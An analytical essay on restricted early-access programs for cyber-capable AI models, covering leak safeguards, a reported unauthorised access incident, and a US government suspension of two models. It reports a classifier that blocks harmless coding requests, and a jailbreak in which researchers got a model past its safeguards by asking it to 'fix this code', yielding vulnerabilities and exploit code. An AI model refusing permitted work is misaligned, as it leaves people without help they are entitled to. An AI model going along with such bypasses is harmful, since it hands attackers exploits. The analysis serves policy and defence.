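For early-access programs, OpenAI's arrangement seems safer because a developer that learns at least the type and severity of a problem can close the account even if the customer does not act. A small utility may not read a weekend warning until Monday or, worse, the person who receives it may be the one misusing the account. A large bank does have people on duty who can judge a warning within minutes, and they know more about the bank's normal work than any outsider. Anthropic did not specify in its announcement whether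 it would suspend a customer that ignored a serious warning.

A more immediate gap concerns organisations exempt from data retention. Until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards becomes generally available, Anthropic lets them use every model in its verification program for internal work without keeping logs. They may be among its most careful customers, but without logs Anthropic is less likely to notice an intruder who works slowly in their accounts. OpenAI, by contrast, requires customers who want no data retention on GPT-6 Cyber to set up Private Safety Processing first.

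### Which safeguard helps against which leak?

The ratings below follow from how each safeguard works. They are not test results.

| Safeguard | Access leak | Findings leak | Distillation | Weight leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Keep out many impostors; don't stop stolen logins | Little effect | Make it harder to use front companies | No effect |
| Phishing-resistant login | Strong against password theft; weak against a disloyal employee | Little effect | Blocks some stolen accounts | No effect |
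| Keys that expire within a week | Limit how long a copied key works | No effect | Interrupt long collection from a stolen key | No effect |
| Approved network addresses | Strong against outsiders using their own machines | No effect | Strong against the same outsiders | No effect |
| Controlled devices and background checks | Some protection against malware and disloyal staff | Some protection for files on those devices | Some protection | No effect |
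| Limits on users | Fewer logins to steal | Little effect once users share reports | Little effect, since one user can send many requests | No effect |
| Stored logs and pattern monitoring | Shorten a leak once someone acts on a warning | Can make it worse, because logs contain findings | Best chance of noticing | Might reveal an attempt to attack the host |
| Output-only access | Strong for customers; the vendor's logins remain | Little effect on customers' reports | Strong, because customers see few of the model's steps | No effect |

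Almost none of these safeguards protect the weights, which recipients never hold. They do little more to protect findings, because the programs focus mostly on controlling who can use a model.

Recipients could protect findings with older methods, such as sending each report only to the people who will fix the flaw and deleting it after the fix. A developer could help by asking applicants where they keep reports of unpatched flaws and who can open them. Neither company's published conditions focus on how recipients handle these reports.

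### What would have helped in April?

Stricter rules for recipients would not have stopped the Mythos Preview incident, because an employee of an Anthropic contractor reportedly helped the outsiders. It is more useful to consider what would have happened if Anthropic had also applied today's conditions to its suppliers.

A list of approved network addresses would probably have done the most to keep the group out. If its members connected from their own computers, as seems likely, the system would have rejected them even with a valid login. Anthropic's condition about outbound connections limits what a recipient's machines can reach, so it wouldn't stop an outsider who had copied a login and used it elsewhere.

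Keys that expire after a week might have halved the length of the incident, which reportedly lasted at least two weeks, if the group used a copied key and its helper didn't supply another. A phishing-resistant login protects well against thieves but much less well against an employee who deliberately lets people in. A background check would have helped only if the employee had a record of similar conduct.

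Monitoring is harder to judge. The group reportedly kept its requests simple to avoid notice, so monitoring only for hacking might have missed them. Monitoring that also flagged a contractor's account connecting from several new places would have had a better chance of catching the group. Stored logs would at least have let Anthropic work out afterwards what the group had asked for.

Output-only access would have prevented the group from prompting the model. But the leak reportedly began with a contractor that tests models, and such contractors usually have to prompt them, so this safeguard would often be impossible for them.

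### Testing the safeguards

Descriptions of these programs come mainly from the companies that run them and cover rules more than results. In explaining its monitoring, neither company says how long a stolen login usually works before someone closes it. That time strongly affects how large a program should be, since halving the time to detection roughly doubled the best number of recipients in the worked example.

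In June, Amazon's researchers tested the filters on Fable 5, a public model, and got restricted information out of it. They did not test whether Anthropic could spot an intruder in an early-access recipient's account.

In a more direct and fairly simple test, a hired team could take over one of a recipient's logins with the recipient's consent, use it as quietly as the Discord group reportedly did, and time how long the developer takes to notice. Repeating the test at a bank, a small utility and a security vendor would show whether the same rules work equally well at all three. Developers could publish the times without revealing how they detect intruders.

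### What the safeguards cost defenders

Defenders who have been approved for access can still be refused. Anthropic warns that its filters may still block permitted work in every tier while it tries to reduce false alarms. OpenAI gives a similar warning, and its systems may switch a user to a different model partway through a task. If this happens while an analyst is dealing with an attack at night, a support form is of little help.

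Reviews also shorten defenders' head start. Red Team applicants can expect to wait two weeks or more, and those who use Mythos through a cloud company wait about five more business days. If the head start lasts five to seven months, a three-week wait takes up 10% to 14% of it. Anthropic reduces the loss by giving applicants access to a lower tier, if they qualify for it, while it continues its review.

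Small operators may find it harder to meet the login rules than to apply for access. A physical key is easy to use, but software that connects through temporary credentials needs someone who can set it up. A utility can avoid that setup by using the model through an ordinary subscription. On Anthropic's Team plans, though, Defense Access applies to every user. A company with two security staff and 30 other employees on the plan can't restrict it to the two, so a thief has 30 more logins to try, and the company gains nothing from the wider access.

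Losing a key can be serious for an individual defender. OpenAI makes users wait 48 hours when they recover an account with a saved recovery key, and someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account for good. The delay protects against thieves who pretend to have lost a key, but it could also keep a volunteer maintainer from using the model for two days while attackers exploit a new flaw.

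Anthropic charges nothing for its customer-controlled logging option, but customers who use their own cloud storage pay for it, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains. They also need staff to investigate warnings. A regional hospital without staff to spare would probably do better to buy a finished service from a vendor that handles the investigations.

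That solution gives AI companies more influence over the security business. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how selective access lets these companies help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. If most hospitals get help through approved vendors, a good security firm that fails the review may lose customers to a worse one that passes.

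Published conditions limit this power somewhat, because a firm can see what evidence it needs. But Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's support staff can't overturn a failed identity check or explain why it failed. Some secrecy is reasonable, because detailed explanations would help impostors pass next time. If an outside reviewer could examine disputed refusals in confidence, honest firms could challenge mistakes without the labs publishing their checks.

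## What happened when the US government narrowed the circle?

Governments, as well as developers, can deny defenders access. In April 2026, the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to admit more organisations to Project Glasswing. In June, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models, and for two weeks no customer could use them. These decisions provide some evidence of the protection and drawbacks that come from limiting access to a smaller group.

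### Seventy more companies

By late April, about 50 organisations had Mythos Preview, and Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 more. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the administration had two objections. Officials worried about misuse, especially because outsiders had just got hold of the model. They also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the model down for the government, whose National Security Agency (NSA) was already using it.

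The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* adds that David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, was among those who thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. Anthropic had signed new supply deals, but the extra capacity would take time to arrive. Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing more recipients with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*.

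The outsiders had reportedly got in through a contractor, so limiting access to 50 recipients would not have closed that route. More recipients do bring more risk. In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, going from 50 to 120 recipients raises the chance of a leak within nine months from 42% to 69%, but still increases the defensive work done by about 18%. The White House's position makes more sense if a leak would be catastrophic. Under that assumption, the best number of recipients in the example fell to about 45.

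The worked example leaves out computing power, which recipients have to share. But Anthropic could have reserved capacity for the NSA, which would have harmed defenders much less than shutting out 70 companies. Outsiders can't check whether capacity was short in April. If it was, the shortage didn't last long, because on 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 organisations, more than twice as many as it had proposed. It did so after what it called several weeks of close collaboration with the government and outside experts.

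The White House therefore only delayed the expansion, by about five weeks. If the head start over people using open-weight models lasted five to seven months, the delay took up roughly a sixth to a quarter of it. Some of the 70 companies would have needed part of those five weeks anyway to sign contracts and set up accounts.

### A voluntary order

President Trump signed an executive order on access to frontier AI models on the day of the June expansion. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". A model is covered if its hacking ability passes a threshold set through classified tests, and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify.

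A participating developer can give the government a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and the two can choose those partners together. The order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory license for releasing a model. An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

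Thirty days would use up 14% to 20% of the head start. During that time, government agencies could repair their own systems while software makers and utilities waited. But the order directs the federal cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate searches for flaws and the distribution of patches, which could result in fewer recipients searching the same code.

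### From a phone call to a shutdown

Ten days later, before the 60 days were up, the government acted outside this framework. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and given Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that night or the next morning.

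Officials spent hours on Friday, 12 June, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. without details of the security concern. It covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

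Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to more than 100 US organisations. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that the new letter exempted named entities, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. So the government stopped checking each user's nationality and approved whole organisations instead, a rule Anthropic could actually enforce.

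Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce can bring back the restrictions if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change.

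| Group | 12 to 26 June | 26 to 30 June | From 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| US organisations on the government's list | No Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 returns | Mythos 5 |
| Other Glasswing partners, including foreign ones | No Mythos 5 | No Mythos 5 | Controls lifted, though Anthropic was still arranging their access with the government on 30 June |
| The public | No Fable 5 | No Fable 5 | Fable 5 returns |

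### What Amazon's researchers found

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, a task its safeguards were supposed to block. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *The Once and Future Fable 3*, a post by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the supposed trick for getting past the safeguards as little more than the request "fix this code".

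Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find the vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tried on the exploit could produce the same demonstration, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. An attacker would therefore have gained nothing from Fable 5 that other models didn't already offer.

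Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the result has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. The security leaders who later protested to the government also believed other models could reproduce the findings.

The comparison shows that the flaws in Amazon's report were easy to find, but it does not show that the same method would have failed on harder ones. Anthropic says the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models, and testers had not found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help. That makes a serious danger unlikely, but officials had one day to decide and could not have known the results of tests that Anthropic ran over the next two weeks.

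Anthropic now uses a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported method more than 99% of the time. But the classifier also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, so June's dispute still makes it harder for programmers to fix their own mistakes.

A shared scale for judging such reports might have helped. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can learn it. Amazon's method would score very low on the first, because weaker models could do the same work. It would probably score high on the last, since anyone can type a request to fix some code.

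### The government's reasons

Officials gave several reasons, some of them stronger than the Amazon report alone. One was the state of the government's own systems. An administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until national security agencies had hardened their defenses, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The day before the directive, Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that, according to the head of the NSA, Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" in hours (Associated Press, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*).

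Nobody has published the conditions of those tests, and a model that starts inside a network has a much easier task than a foreign spy. But even if Warner's account is exaggerated, officials had good reason to want more time. It is less clear whether the directive gave them much, because GPT-5.5, which had nearly matched Mythos Preview in tests, stayed on sale. Officials considered Mythos a greater threat than any other model, though, and they may have been right about the new Mythos 5.

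Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Some officials also suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson told Albergotti that the White House had not raised Chinese access when the two sides discussed the jailbreak and the export controls.

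Officials had also lost confidence in Anthropic. Sacks wrote that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak as a minor risk and refused to fix it. Axios reported in *They screwed us* (2026) that a source close to the company denied it had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic also says the government explicitly approved Fable 5's release, which makes it harder to blame the company alone.

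The dispute over SK Telecom added to this distrust. The White House says it threatened export controls when it learned that the South Korean carrier had Mythos. WIRED's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic's Mythos Controversy* cites people close to Anthropic who say that there was no such threat and that the company simply complied.

SK Telecom does very little business of its own in China, where it earned about $1.9 million and employed seven people in 2024. It also holds a stake worth roughly $17 million in a joint venture with China Unicom, a state-owned carrier. Other companies in its parent, SK Group, have larger ties to China. One of them, the chipmaker SK hynix, joined Glasswing in the same expansion, according to Tom's Hardware. If ties to the parent group were the problem, officials would have had a similar reason to worry about SK hynix, but the reported demand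 concerned only SK Telecom. Officials may have known something about the company that they couldn't publish and that a developer couldn't easily learn by itself.

None of these reasons fits the scope of the directive very well. A trick that gets around Fable 5's safeguards doesn't justify taking Mythos 5 away from a vetted American bank, because the bank's version already has fewer safeguards. Worries about foreign spies explain restrictions on foreign users, but a company can't easily exclude every foreign employee within hours. The government implicitly accepted this when it restored access for vetted US organisations four days before the public.

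The legal authority for the directive was also doubtful. The Commerce Department had never used this power before, according to an expert cited by Reuters. Export rules cover the release of technology to a foreigner, but users of a hosted model never receive the weights. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an exchange of prompts and answers as a release. The government could reply that access makes distillation possible. A company challenged the directive in court on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the question may remain unsettled.

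### What defenders lost

On 14 June, security leaders published the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, addressed to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised it. More than 40 people had signed by that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They included people from Google, Nvidia and Adobe, who signed as individuals.

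The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" at it. They argued that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind and that the Chinese government probably had better ones in private. They concluded that taking the best tools from defenders was dangerous and had no real benefit. They asked for rules based on scientific tests and made through a democratic process. They also wanted companies to have time to fix problems before the government acts.

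Their two main claims are in tension. If many other models can do the same work, losing Mythos for a few weeks can't hurt defenders very much. The claims are compatible only if Mythos-class models are better at hard problems and Amazon's examples were easy ones. That is plausible, but then an attacker who got around the safeguards more thoroughly would also benefit.

The loss was probably smaller than "shutdown" suggests. Mythos 5 had been out for only three days, and few partners had access. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so Glasswing members should still have been able to use Mythos Preview. For the listed US organisations, the interruption lasted two weeks, less than a tenth of the head start, and they may have done much of the same work with the older model. The letter contains no estimate of how many repairs the order delayed.

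Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, described less visible problems in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Security teams employ many foreigners, so a ban based on nationality can split a team in the middle of a repair. It can also encourage people to find workarounds that nobody monitors. Colleagues who share an approved engineer's login would create the kind of access leak the government wanted to prevent.

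The longer-term effect on developers may be worse. An anonymous legal expert told Bloomberg Government that companies would have less reason to volunteer for government testing if officials could approve a model and then force it off the market days later. Stamos told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". His claim turned out to be too strong, because both models came back within three weeks and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all since given defenders stronger ones.

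### Allies and foreign operators

Samsung and South Korea's internet security agency were among the Korean organisations that joined Glasswing in the 2 June expansion. Ten days later, a US order could have stopped all of these organisations from using Mythos 5. Seo (2026) reported in *美, 앤트로픽 '미토스5' 외국인 접근 제한* that South Korea's science ministry had to ask Anthropic what had happened. Listed US companies regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and could share it with their foreign employees, while Korean and European operators running the same software still had to wait.

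Excluding foreign operators also weakens American security. US companies depend on chips, software and networks from allied countries, and a flaw in a Samsung product affects American customers. A government that worries about one foreign company can ask for its removal, as the White House did with SK Telecom, without cutting off every ally.

European organisations had also sought access, and G7 governments reportedly discussed how to treat allies as trusted partners. But the US executive order gives allied governments no part in choosing those partners. A G7 agreement would protect a European bank from a sudden cutoff only if Washington agreed to limit its own powers. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called those powers a "kill switch" and saw what happened in June as a reason for Europe to build its own AI. If more countries build their own, they will depend less on American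 decisions, but more developers will have models that could leak.

OpenAI also let the US government decide who could use its new model first, although it had received no export-control order. According to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, OpenAI limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". The restriction was temporary, and by August GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's general model, but it came only weeks after an order that ruled out mandatory licensing.

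### Who should choose the recipients?

Developers know their models best and can see how each account behaves. They also sell those models, and some of the organisations they choose for early access are their investors. SK Telecom put $100 million into Anthropic in 2023, and Samsung and SK hynix have invested too. All three have systems or products worth protecting, so choosing them doesn't prove favouritism. But Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and a small hospital can't lobby as well as a company that owns shares in the developer.

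Governments can see threats that developers can't, such as secret ties between a company and a foreign intelligence service. They can also weigh the danger to people outside the program, who have no contract with Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks the White House needs the power to take a dangerous model offline, but had no good reason to use it in June.

But the US government is also a user. In April it wanted to protect its own share of computing power, and the June order lets it get access first. On 10 June, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that agencies' technology leaders still had no clear direction on how to get and use the model. If the government reserves early access for agencies that aren't ready to use it, other defenders lose time they need.

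The government was also in a separate dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that this influenced the June decision. There is no proof that it did, but because officials acted through an unexplained letter, outsiders can't tell whether the motive was security or a grudge. Neil Chilson, of the policy group the Abundance Institute, predicted that companies would spend their time competing for political favours.

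An independent body would have no product to sell and no networks of its own to protect. It could publish its criteria and give rejected applicants reasons. But it would need people who understand these models and access to secret intelligence. It would also have to work quickly, because taking three months to approve a water utility would use up about half the head start. No such body exists for these programs, and the executive order leaves selection to developers and the government.

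An independent body would be better used to settle disputes, because most applications are routine. Developers could keep admitting recipients under published conditions, and the government could object to a particular one, as it did with SK Telecom. In an emergency, the government could suspend that recipient at once but would have to show the body its evidence within a few days. Companies that developers reject could appeal to the same body.

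The reviewer should also examine any government request to reserve capacity or delay other recipients for its own benefit. The NSA may sometimes have the strongest case for going first, particularly if Warner's account of the classified systems is even roughly right. But it would have to explain why its repairs were more urgent than those of the hospitals and utilities it was asking to wait. This check would matter most for Anthropic's highest tier, where the company already reviews applicants jointly with the US government.
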